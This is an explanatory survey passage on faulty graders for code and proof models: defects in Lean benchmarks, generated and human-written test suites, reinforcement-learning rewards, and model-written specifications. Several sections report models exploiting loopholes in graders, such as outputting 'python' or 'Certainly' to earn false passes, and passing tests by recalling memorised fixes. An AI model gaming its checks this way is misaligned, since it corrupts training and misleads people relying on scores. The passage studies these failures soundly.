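Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for errors in five widely used sets of Lean problems. They wrote programs that search for three kinds of serious defect. One program tries small values to find a counterexample to the theorem. Another tries to derive a contradiction from the assumptions, which would make the theorem vacuous. A third looks for *axioms*, claims that Lean accepts without proof and that a prover could cite. Other checks warn about risky operations, such as division by a number that might be 0.

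In one problem from the FormalMATH benchmark, M is the set of numbers a² + 1 and N is the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. The task is to prove that M is a proper subset of N. In ordinary arithmetic, N contains 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, while M starts at 2. In Lean's natural numbers, subtraction never goes below 0, so b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the smallest member of N is 5. The formal theorem is therefore false, because 2 is in M but not in N.

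An early version of a problem in CombiBench, a benchmark for combinatorics, was vacuous. The problem concerns an infinite sequence of letters that repeats every N places and has no shorter period. The Lean version expressed this by assuming that no natural number below N is a period. But 0 is always a period, since shifting a sequence by zero places doesn't change it. A model therefore proved the theorem by deriving a contradiction from the assumptions.

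The table shows some of the results. A *proven defect* comes with a machine-checked demonstration that the statement is unprovable or vacuous, or that the file contains an unsound axiom. One statement can account for several findings.

| Benchmark version | Problems | All findings | Proven defects | Axioms | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH, full set | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 | 0 | 55 |
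| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 | 199 | 5 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| ProofNet, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| miniF2F, early Lean 4 version | 488 | 79 | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| miniF2F, Harmonic's version | 485 | 74 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The researchers counted 4,833 findings and 398 proven defects across the 13 versions they checked. The totals include some problems more than once because several versions of the same benchmark share them. Half of the proven defects were the axioms in ProverBench. Many of the other findings are only warnings, and some are false alarms.

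A benchmark with no proven defects can still contain unfaithful statements. One miniF2F problem defines a new operation, a ∗ b = aᵇ + bᵃ, and requires a proof that 2 ∗ 6 = 100. Harmonic's version only requires a proof that 2⁶ + 6² = 100. This statement is true and not vacuous, so the programs cannot prove it defective, but the solver no longer has to apply the definition.

The researchers also asked language models to look for errors of meaning in 92 problems, asking separately about each of six kinds of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest accuracy, found 87% of the labeled errors, but only 30% of its reports were correct, so a person would have to review them all.

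To see how defects affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues selected 20 unprovable statements and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B solved none of the originals but three and two, respectively, of the corrected versions. Correcting overly weak statements in ProofNet lowered the scores of the provers tested. If a benchmark contains both unprovable and overly weak statements, their effects can partly cancel, so the overall score may look plausible even if many statements are wrong.

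## Generated tests as graders in training and benchmarks

A faulty checker in a benchmark distorts a score, but one used in training can change the model, because developers use test results to decide which programs the model should write more often.

Developers can use generated tests to train a model by *reinforcement learning*. For each problem, the model writes a group of programs, perhaps eight. Each program that passes the whole test suite gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average and adjusts the model to make programs like the above-average ones more likely. If all the programs pass or all of them fail, the model learns nothing from that group.

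Training of this kind needs tests for thousands of problems. Programming contests are a good source of problems, but He, Choi and colleagues (2025) point out in *HARDTESTGEN* that most contest sites keep their tests private and that submitting every program to the site would take far too long. *HARDTESTGEN* instead uses GPT-4o to generate the tests, for about $0.23 per problem. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *CodeContests+* that more than 100,000 problems have a public description and a public correct solution, which is all their test generator needs.

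### The expected reward

A test suite used to assign rewards has two error rates. The *false-pass rate* a is the probability that an incorrect program passes, which is high when the suite is too weak. The *false-fail rate* b is the probability that a correct program fails, which is high when the suite is too strong.

Suppose a model writes a right program with probability p. It can earn a reward by writing a right program that passes, which has probability p(1−b), or a wrong program that passes, which has probability (1−p)a. Its expected reward is therefore

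p(1−b) + (1−p)a = a + p(1−a−b).

The table shows the expected reward before and after a model improves from 30% to 60% right programs.

| Test suite | Reward at p = 0.3 | Reward at p = 0.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| a = 0.2, b = 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.62 | +0.21 |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| a = 0.6, b = 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.48 | −0.06 |

With the second suite, the reward still rises as the model improves, but by 30% less than it should. The last suite gives a higher reward as the model gets worse.

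Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how the factor 1−a−b affects a whole training run. In their mathematical model, the share of right programs climbs towards 100% whenever a + b is below 1, and the errors only slow it down. When a + b is exactly 1, training drifts without direction, and above 1 wrong programs come to dominate. They saw the same boundary when they trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards. False fails slow the last stretch of training more than false passes do. After t steps, the share of wrong programs falls as 1/t² if right programs never fail, but only as 1/t if they sometimes do. The language model must also write a right program now and then, or training has nothing to reinforce.

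Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added random errors to the rewards while training Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The final result was within 1 percentage point of the result with clean rewards at noise rates of up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. The confidence intervals include larger losses.

### Errors that repeat

Both results assume that the grader's errors are random and independent on each attempt. Under that assumption, a sorting program that drops repeated numbers might pass by luck on 20% of attempts, but it would fail the other 80% and so receive less reward on average than a correct program. Errors in real tests are not random in this way. If no list in the test suite contains a repeated number, the program passes every time and receives the same reward as a correct one.

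Suppose that 30% of a model's programs are right, 10% wrongly drop repeats but pass the tests, and 60% are wrong in ways that the tests catch. If no right program fails, b is 0 and the false-pass rate, a, is 10/70, or about 0.14. The factor 1−a−b is then high, at 0.86. However, a depends on which wrong programs the model writes. If a model always dropped repeats, it would earn the full reward, and the formula would still hold, but a would be 1. The rate measured before training may therefore differ greatly from the rate at the end.

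Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, show that training with a faulty grader can go badly. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where they could check every answer exactly and then add errors to the grades by a rule.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors at a moderate rate | slower, with a similar final result |
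| Rejects right answers in a certain format | slower, with a similar final result |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | improvement stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | improvement stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | accuracy falls to almost zero |

The models avoided the repeated false fails by no longer using the rejected format, but they learned to exploit the false passes. Under the rule for nearly right answers, the false-pass rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50, after which nearly every answer earned a reward and the model had nothing left to learn from. The keywords "Certainly" and "python" had different effects because a model can open a correct calculation with "Certainly", but with "python" it began to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. Accuracy could collapse even when the false-pass rate started very low.

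This setting was artificial, with one loophole that worked on every problem. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the loopholes that ordinary tests already have. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP problems, once with the original tests (about three per problem) and once with about 105 generated tests per problem from the EvalPlus project. On new problems, the model trained with the original tests scored 0.2 points lower, and a loss of more than 0.75 points is unlikely. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, so the model did not learn to exploit the gaps. This share did not grow in two other small models either.

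Zhang then examined all 2,821 of these programs from the first model and confirmed that 48% were wrong. The rest had failed for other reasons, such as a time limit or a faulty test in the larger suite. The untrained models already made the same mistakes as the trained ones.

A model can learn a mistake that the tests always accept, but it doesn't always do so. In Zhang's experiment, each weak test suite accepted different mistakes, so no single trick was rewarded everywhere, and training lasted only 400 steps. Such mistakes did not become more common in that time or when training continued to 800 steps, but larger models might behave differently.

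Developers can look for weak test suites before they train. Zhang had the model write 16 programs per problem beforehand and flagged the problems where at least one program passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. During training, 46% of the rewarded programs on the flagged problems failed the larger suite, compared with 2% on the others. The method needs a stronger suite for comparison, and a developer who has one could train with it instead.

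### HardTests

Three studies from 2025 measured how well generated tests distinguish correct solutions to programming contest problems from incorrect ones. In the methods they propose, a model produces only the test inputs. The expected outputs come from running programs known to be correct, which avoids assertions copied from faulty code.

He et al. built HardTests, a set of 26,600 problems with tests. GPT-4o wrote some small inputs directly. It also wrote programs that generate random inputs, inputs for each possible kind of answer (such as "yes" and "no"), and inputs meant to make particular bad solutions fail. In one problem, a program must compute the sum of the distances from every point of a tree to its root. A program that walks each path separately is fast enough on random trees, which are shallow, but far too slow on a tree that is one long chain. A random generator will hardly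 ever produce that chain, so the test writer has to include it deliberately.

GPT-4o also wrote a function for each problem that discards invalid inputs. The researchers then ran up to eight human-written solutions on the remaining inputs and accepted the outputs if two solutions agreed on more than 90% of them.

HardTests compares its tests with those from two older collections, TACO and CodeContests. A model wrote TACO's inputs directly, while a program produced CodeContests' inputs by altering existing ones. To determine which programs were correct, the paper used the contest sites' verdicts, or official tests where these were public. The figures are averages over difficulty levels.

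| Programs written by | Tests | Wrong programs among those that passed | Right programs that failed (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | TACO | 39.0% | 21.0% |
| | CodeContests | 48.4% | 14.0% |
| | HardTests | 20.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o | TACO | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| | CodeContests | 15.3% | 11.0% |
| | HardTests | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| People | TACO | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| | CodeContests | 22.1% | 13.7% |
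| | HardTests | 20.9% | 7.0% |

The third column differs from the false-pass rate because it also depends on how many programs were wrong to begin with, as does the share of an LLM judge's rejections that are real errors. This dependence is partly why the figures are so much worse for hard problems. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs for the hardest problems, 44% of those that passed HardTests were wrong, as were 82% of those that passed TACO's tests.

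To see the effect on training, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, once with each set of tests, and then gave each trained version 105 new problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

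The gain with a single attempt is about one problem out of 105. The gain with ten attempts is more convincing, at about nine problems.

### CodeContests+

Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced the tests in CodeContests. In their system, one model writes a program that generates inputs, along with about 20 commands for running it, and a second model writes a program that checks whether each input obeys the problem's rules. If an input breaks a rule, the first model gets an error message and tries again. For problems with several right answers, the system also writes a program that accepts any of them.

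Only 67% of the 1.18 million generated tests in the original CodeContests passed these checks. The others contained inputs that the problem doesn't allow, such as a graph with a loop where the description rules out loops. A correct program may well fail on such an input.

They then ran both sets of tests on 1.72 million submissions that the contest sites had already judged. They report the rates for each problem instead of an overall average. For more than 4,000 of about 10,000 problems, the original tests failed at least 90% of right programs and at least 90% of wrong ones. By the formula above, such tests carry almost no signal. A test suite that fails everything has a = 0 and b = 1, so 1−a−b is 0 even though the suite passes no wrong programs. With the new tests, both rates were acceptable on nearly twice as many problems.

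For training, the researchers kept the problems where the new tests passed at least 90% of correct programs and failed at least 90% of incorrect ones. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on these problems scored slightly higher on LiveCodeBench than one trained with the original tests: 96.5% compared with 95.8% on easy problems, 81.2% compared with 78.6% on medium ones, and 34.0% compared with 32.9% on hard ones. These gains are surprisingly small given how bad the original tests were. One possible reason is that a problem that every program fails adds nothing to training but does little harm.

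### Why more tests don't always help

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on wrong programs that people submitted to contests. Its method, SAGA, shows a model ten correct solutions to each problem so that the model can work out which special cases matter. SAGA also pairs a wrong submission with the same person's later correct one and looks for inputs that make the two programs give different outputs. The table gives the results for 270 recent problems with 50 tests each.

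| Method | Wrong submissions that passed (a) | Problems where every known wrong submission failed |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes inputs and outputs (TestChain) | 31.7% | 11.9% |
| Altered versions of existing inputs (EvalPlus) | 28.9% | 15.2% |
| Random inputs, outputs from a correct solution | 18.9% | 16.7% |
| SAGA | 9.4% | 32.6% |

Even with SAGA, at least one submission known to be wrong passed the tests on two thirds of the problems. Ma and colleagues argue that better tests would improve training, but they used their tests to evaluate models and to train a test generator, not to reward a model for writing code.

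They also explain why adding more random tests stops helping. If one test misses a mistake, similar tests will probably miss it too. Let q be the chance that a single test catches a wrong program, and r the correlation between tests. However many tests there are, they are worth only about 1/r independent ones, so the share of wrong programs they catch levels off near

1 − (1−q)^(1/r).

With q = 0.3 and r = 0.2, an unlimited number of tests catches about 83% of wrong programs, the same as five independent tests. Catching more requires tests that differ more from each other.

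Papers from 2026 try to correct both kinds of error. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) starts from faulty programs and groups them by which tests they pass and fail, so that the final suite covers many different mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) runs generated tests on programs labeled correct and removes the tests that too many of them fail. Some of the removed tests had inputs so large that most correct programs timed out, and others had inputs outside the problem's limits. This filtering could also remove a valid test if it exposes a bug shared by many of the programs labeled correct.

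### Tests for the mistakes that models make

If a model misunderstands a problem, it may write a wrong program and also fail to think of the test that would expose it. Ma and colleagues found some support for this. Models' solutions passed the complete tests that the models themselves had written much more often than they passed the contest's official tests.

Tests built mainly with models have been found to miss a larger share of human mistakes than of model mistakes. The models' mistakes were less varied than people's. Generated tests can therefore catch typical model errors better than they catch human errors, and still miss errors that come from the test writer's own misreading.

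The HardTests results fit this only partly. On programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, HardTests let through far fewer wrong programs than TACO's tests did, but on programs by people it did slightly worse than TACO. He and colleagues attribute the difference to slow programs, which made up 30% of the models' wrong programs and 15% of people's. Large generated inputs are good at exposing slow programs, but models need a program to generate such inputs because they can't write out a graph with a million points themselves. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), tests by Qwen3-32B exposed 52% of programs that gave wrong answers but only 21% of those that were too slow.

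If a model writes a test's expected output, misreading the problem makes the test wrong. If a correct human-written program produces the output instead, the model's misreading can only affect the choice of inputs, so the test is still valid, though it may miss mistakes in the code being tested.

Gaps in tests also affect the training results above, because both experiments measured success on LiveCodeBench. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to the contest site LeetCode, where 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of the solutions to hard ones failed. Some of the measured gains or losses may therefore come from errors in the benchmark.

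### Training the coder and the tester together

Developers can train a model to write better programs and better tests at the same time, instead of generating all the tests in advance. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such a system, called CURE. For each problem, a single model writes several programs and several tests, and the system runs every program on every test.

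If the model were rewarded only for agreement between its programs and tests, it could earn full rewards by making the same mistake in both. For the function that counts the days between two dates, it could subtract the dates in the wrong order and write a test that expects −2. CURE prevents this by using existing tests for each problem, which the model does not write. A program's reward is the number of these tests it passes, so the generated tests don't affect that reward.

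The existing tests also sort the programs into right and wrong ones, and this sorting determines the reward for each generated test. In effect, a test that every right program passes earns one point for each wrong program that fails it. A test that any right program fails earns no points and loses one for each wrong program that passes it.

Suppose four programs are correct and six are wrong. A test that accepts all four correct programs and rejects five of the wrong ones gets a reward of 5. A test that accepts everything gets 0, and one that rejects a correct program and accepts two wrong ones gets −2. This scoring rewards the model for tests that are neither too strong nor too weak.

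This arrangement relies on the existing tests. If they are too weak, some wrong programs count as right, and the model loses reward for generating a test that exposes one. It would then learn to write tests with the same gaps. In *Code-A1* (2026), one model writes programs and another writes tests, with opposing goals. This system also needs to check that the tests are valid, because otherwise the test-writing model could win with tests that are impossible to pass.

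### Audits of tests written by people

Human-written tests are also imperfect graders. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, asks models to fix reported problems in real Python projects. Most of its tests come from the projects' developers, who wrote them to accompany their own fixes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes turning such changes into training tasks by separating the fix from its tests and checking that the tests fail before the fix and pass after it. This check doesn't show whether the tests would accept other correct fixes.

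OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests were too strict, for example because they required a function name that isn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description doesn't include.

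OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its model o3 often failed them. Problems with unfair tests are likely to end up in such a group, so the share found to be flawed does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found flaws in about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and does not show how many of the other 362 are flawed.

OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes, which suggests they had seen them in training. A model that remembers the original fix can use a function name that the tests require but the task description doesn't mention, so it can pass where a more skilled model fails.

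OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Within eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, using an automated system that looked for faults in the tasks and in models' failed attempts, and concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The top-scoring model must have passed some of the broken tasks, because it could not have scored much above 70% on the others alone. OpenAI ran both audits, and its models compete on both benchmarks.

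The same flaws affect training. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examines SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks of this kind, and finds that individual assertions in the tests reject correct fixes. An assertion may, for example, require the exact wording of an error message. This is reasonable in the original project, where a change in wording might be a mistake, but a model given only the problem report can match the wording only by chance. If every attempt fails for this reason, the model learns nothing from the task. If one attempt happens to use the right words, training reinforces it over others that fixed the problem equally well.

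These audits can't show whether people or models write better tests. They mainly looked for tests that reject correct work, while the contest studies used thousands of programs with known verdicts to measure both how often tests reject correct programs and how often they accept incorrect ones. Bug reports for large projects also rarely state the required output as exactly as contest problems do.

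## Whether delegating the checker removes the error or moves it

A checker can be wrong, so one written by a model has to be checked too. A second model could do that, but its verdicts would also need checking, and the chain ends only with a person who knows what the program is for. By this argument, delegating the checker to a model moves the error rather than removing it. The error ends up in the checker, where it lets wrong programs pass, instead of in the program, where a test or proof might catch it.

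Lahiri argues that developers can run code against tests but have no equivalent check for a newly generated specification, because the intent exists only in the user's head. He also expects the specification to matter more as people read less of the code that models write. He still wants models to write specifications, and he calls validating them the central bottleneck. He proposes testing specifications against altered outputs, comparing them with the code and its documentation, and asking the user about whatever remains unclear.

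The chain of checks does no harm if each step is easier to check than the one before. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a specification is easier for a person to judge than a program is, and whether models write specifications worth judging.

### Obvious properties and subtle ones

Hillel Wayne, a consultant on formal specification, doubts that language models help beginners write good specifications in TLA+, a language for describing and checking system designs. His article *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026) examines what happens when beginners use the models. About a year earlier, he had argued that they make TLA+ experts much more productive. By his count, 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub now contain the word "Claude".

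His main example is a project whose author had a model write specifications in TLA+ and in Alloy, a language whose tool searches all small cases for a counterexample. The Alloy specification describes when a system may import a "snapshot" of data. It defines an import as allowed if the policy permits unsigned imports or the snapshot is signed. It then asks the tool to check two properties:

- If the policy forbids unsigned imports and the snapshot is unsigned, the import is not allowed.
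- If the snapshot is signed, the import is allowed.

Both follow from the definition alone, so they hold however the rest of the system works. At most they would reveal a typing error in the definition.

The specification gives every snapshot a label, signed or unsigned, and a separate set of signatures, but nothing connects the two. The system could therefore import a snapshot labeled "signed" that has no signatures, and both properties would still hold. A more useful property could have required the label to match the signatures.

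The TLA+ specification has a similar weakness. A single step records that the system has detected an attack and sets the decision to "block". The property to check is that the decision is "block" whenever the system has detected an attack. That could fail if the author forgot to update a variable, which is the kind of mistake Wayne calls obvious. He argues that formal methods are worth the effort for subtle properties, which fail because of the timing of parallel processes or because of two events several steps apart.

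Wayne gives a counterexample to his own claim. Cheng Huang, an engineer, also used a model and obtained the property that a read never returns a version of a piece of data older than one already committed. A system violates this property if it commits a new version and later serves an old copy, perhaps from another machine. Wayne suggests that Huang's result may have been better because the system already had a complete specification in another language and because Huang is an expert. If only experts get good specifications from a model, it is of little help to other people who need to write them.

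Expertise didn't always help either. Wayne and a client gave Claude explicit instructions but still couldn't get it to write a good *liveness* property, which requires that something eventually happens (for example, that every request gets an answer), or a good property about how the system may change from one step to the next.

This evidence is limited to one project and Wayne's experience with clients. The Alloy specification doesn't compile, so its author evidently never ran it, and Wayne acknowledged in March 2026 that his article might be out of date by June. But missing requirements were also the main fault in Claude Opus 4.6's wrong specifications in the CLEVER audit.

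### The case for moving the work to specifications

Wayne's article names two essays that take the opposite view. In one of them, *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that proofs could become cheap enough for ordinary projects if models write them. The verified operating-system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C as of 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. For most software, bugs cost less than a proof on that scale. Proof steps that a model invents do no damage, because the proof checker rejects them.

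Kleppmann concedes that the challenge will then move to the specification, and that reading and writing one still takes expertise. He argues that this is progress because writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof by hand. He also expects models to translate between formal and ordinary language, and considers the risk of losing subtleties in translation manageable.

The first part of that answer, about labor, is convincing, but it leaves open how often the specifications will be wrong. The essay gives no evidence for the second part, and the misformalizations in earlier sections suggest that the risk is considerable, at least without review.

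In the essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created Lean, claims that a specification is easier to write than an optimized program. For cases where it isn't, he suggests using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification. The user and a model write the slow program together, then the model writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same result.

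This helps the user, who can run the simple program on a few examples and see what it does. It doesn't protect against misreading the request. If the simple version of `remove_duplicates` keeps one copy of each number and the user wanted repeated numbers gone entirely, the fast version will provably match the simple one and be wrong in the same way.

De Moura's main example is an experiment by his colleague Kim Morrison. Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The theorem is three lines long, and a programmer can understand it without reading the compressor. It explicitly covers only data smaller than 1,024³ bytes, a limit that De Moura explains the model chose to make the proof easier. Anyone would have taken longer to find such a limit in the code.

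But many faulty programs would also satisfy the theorem. A "compressor" that returns its input unchanged would satisfy it if the decompressor did the same. The theorem would also hold if the model misread the file format and put the bytes of a number in the wrong order, both when compressing and when decompressing. The two mistakes would cancel out, but no other program could read the files. As a safeguard against this, the experiment also checked that the Lean version passed zlib's existing tests, which the model had not written.

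De Moura argues that when tests and code share the same wrong assumptions, testing finds nothing, whereas trying to write a proof exposes them. This is true when only the program or only the specification contains the assumption, because the proof then fails and someone has to find out why. If both contain it, the proof succeeds. He also gives the example of a cryptographic library whose running time depends on a secret key, which an attacker could exploit. He writes that a proof would catch this, but it would do so only because the specification in his example requires constant running time. A model writing the specification from a request for "a cryptographic library" would have to add that requirement itself.

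A specification also gives reviewers something fixed to check. They can test it with wrong outputs or run automated provers on it, as the maintainers of Formal Conjectures do, and anyone can repeat the checks later. De Moura mentions Rabia, a protocol that lets several computers agree on a result. While verifying Rabia, the developers of the tool Veil found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification that had gone unnoticed in two other tools. This supports repeated checking, but it also shows that a formal verification can be published with a fault in it.

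A specification saves more work the longer it stays unchanged. Lahiri points out that most software development involves changing existing code. The user then has to specify both what should change and what should stay the same, and can introduce a new error with each revision of the specification.

The saving is clearest where the specification replaces the program. Lahiri describes 3DGen, in which models translate the written standards for network data into a special-purpose formal language. A verified tool then generates the code that reads the data. The system has produced code for 20 standard formats. Reviewers can concentrate on the specification because there is no separately written program that could contain matching mistakes. But if the model misreads the standard, the generated code will contain the same error.

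### When the program and the checker share a misreading

A small calculation helps to compare the two positions. The figures are illustrative and don't come from any study.

Suppose 10% of a model's programs are wrong and the checker accepts 20% of the wrong ones, whatever the mistake. Then 2% of all programs are wrong but accepted. Now suppose that for half of the wrong programs, the program and the checker are based on the same misreading of the request. The checker accepts all of those, which make up 5% of all programs, and 20% of the other wrong ones, which make up another 1%. This triples the share of programs that are wrong but accepted, to 6%.

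In general, let w be the share of programs that are wrong, s the share of those whose checker has the same misreading, and a the share of the remaining wrong programs that the checker accepts. The share of all programs that are wrong and get through is

w[s + (1−s)a].

The table gives this share for w = 10%.

| Wrong programs whose checker has the same misreading (s) | Get through if a = 20% | Get through if a = 5% |
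|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| 25% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The checker is useless only in the last row. When s is 50%, it still stops four in ten wrong programs, so the claim that delegation *only* moves the error is too strong. Kleppmann and de Moura are right that a model-written checker can be much better than none.

Adding tests or proving more properties lowers a, but the second column of results shows that cutting a from 20% to 5% makes little difference if s is 50%. The share can't fall below w times s, here 5%, however thorough the checker is. Better programming has a similar limit. If a new model avoided every mistake except the shared misreadings, only 5% of its programs would be wrong, but the checker would accept all of those wrong programs.

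The share can fall below that limit only if the misreadings become rarer or someone notices them. If a person reading the specification spots half of the shared misreadings and no other errors, the share falls from 6% to 3.5%, a larger drop than the stricter checker achieves.

If a model copies an error from faulty code into a specification, checking the code against that specification won't reveal the error, just as it wouldn't if both came from the same misreading of the requirements. Hiding the code from the model that writes the specification reduces this copying, but two models may still interpret an ambiguous requirement the same way.

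### How often models make the same mistake

None of the studies here measured s for programs and their specifications. Researchers have measured a related quantity, how often different models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used models' answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

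| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Choosing a second model from another company helps only a little. On Helm, after adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered more, and the most accurate models had the most similar errors, even when they were from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models.

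In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a different measure of similarity, which includes the probabilities models assign to each answer. According to Kim and colleagues, Goel's team also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

The 60% applies only when both models are wrong, so it is not an estimate of s, which covers all the cases in which the program is wrong. The model that writes the checker may get some of those cases right. If it misread half of them (a guess), and 60% of its misreadings matched the program's, s would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. With the figures from the first calculation, 4.4% of all programs would then be wrong and still pass the checker.

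Programs also differ from multiple-choice questions because a program can be wrong in countless ways, which should make identical mistakes rarer. But an ambiguous request often has only two or three plausible readings, so choosing among them is more like answering a multiple-choice question. If the same model writes both the program and the checker, as in many of the systems described earlier, the two presumably share mistakes more often than if different models wrote them.

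Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading other models, which is closer to the case of a program and its checker. This check was too weak in that a wrong answer counted as right if the grading model had made the same mistake. It was also too strong, because a right answer counted as wrong if the grading model had got the question wrong. Every grader they examined on Helm tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, and it underrated more accurate ones.

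*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Sampling several specifications and keeping the most common one would likewise preserve errors that the samples share.

However, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the models disagreed on nearly every question that some of them got wrong. A majority vote discards this disagreement, but a tool could use it to decide what to ask the user.

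### Asking the user to approve tests

A system called TiCoder does this with programs. The user describes a function, and a model writes several candidate programs and several tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program and shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly. Each test gets the score

min(p, f) / max(p, f),

where p is the number of programs that pass it and f the number that fail. The user says whether the test is right, and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

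Suppose TiCoder has ten programs for "remove duplicates", of which six keep one copy of each number and four drop every number that repeats. A test whose expected output for [1,2,3,2,4] is [1,2,3,4] passes on six programs and fails on four, for a score of 0.67 (4/6). A user who wanted [1,3,4] rejects the test, and TiCoder needs only that one judgment to discard the six programs based on the wrong reading of the request.

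Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried this with 15 programmers. Lahiri, who coauthored the study, later described them as professional developers, but the study's table lists nine of them under academia. Each participant did three short Python tasks, using a different assistant for each. In each task, they had to pick the correct suggestion out of five, if there was one. One assistant showed all five suggestions. Another first had them approve or reject two tests, and the third showed only the tests' inputs and had them supply the correct outputs. These last two assistants then removed the suggestions that conflicted with the participant's answers.

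| Result | No tests | Approve or reject tests | Supply outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time per task | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Self-reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time were not. Participants reported a significantly lower mental load with both kinds of test.

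One task shows why supplying outputs was harder than approving proposed ones. The function had to return the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0, so the answer for [1,2,4,6] is 0. All the participants who saw 0 proposed approved it, but half of those who had to work out the answer themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved a 3 if the tool had proposed it. In another task, the tool did propose a wrong answer, and everyone who saw that test rejected it. A wrong reply from the user removes every correct program.

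The study has only 15 results for each assistant, and its design favored TiCoder. The researchers chose tests that each exposed one or two of the faulty suggestions. They also explained the tasks, so participants had a clear intent, though not their own. Having fewer suggestions left made guessing easier, but this can't account for most of the gain, because a random choice is right 25% to 33% of the time with three or four suggestions and 20% of the time with five.

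A larger experiment used reference solutions instead of people to answer TiCoder's questions. On MBPP, GPT-4's first suggestion was correct for 67% of problems before any questions, 82% after one and 84% after five. When the reference solution also supplied the right outputs, the average gain after five questions was 46 percentage points according to the study's text, but its table implies about 33. Real users would gain less, because they sometimes answer wrongly.

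TiCoder finds misreadings on which the candidate programs differ. If all ten programs keep one copy of each number, the test that expects [1,2,3,4] passes on all of them and gets a score of 0, so TiCoder shows it last, if at all. The ranking gives the lowest priority to the tests that could expose a misreading shared by every program. A user who sees such a test can still reject it, which would at least reveal that none of the programs is right. Approved tests also cover only a few inputs, and Lahiri notes that generating enough different candidates becomes expensive when the code is long or the task involves several functions.

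### Translating the specification back into English

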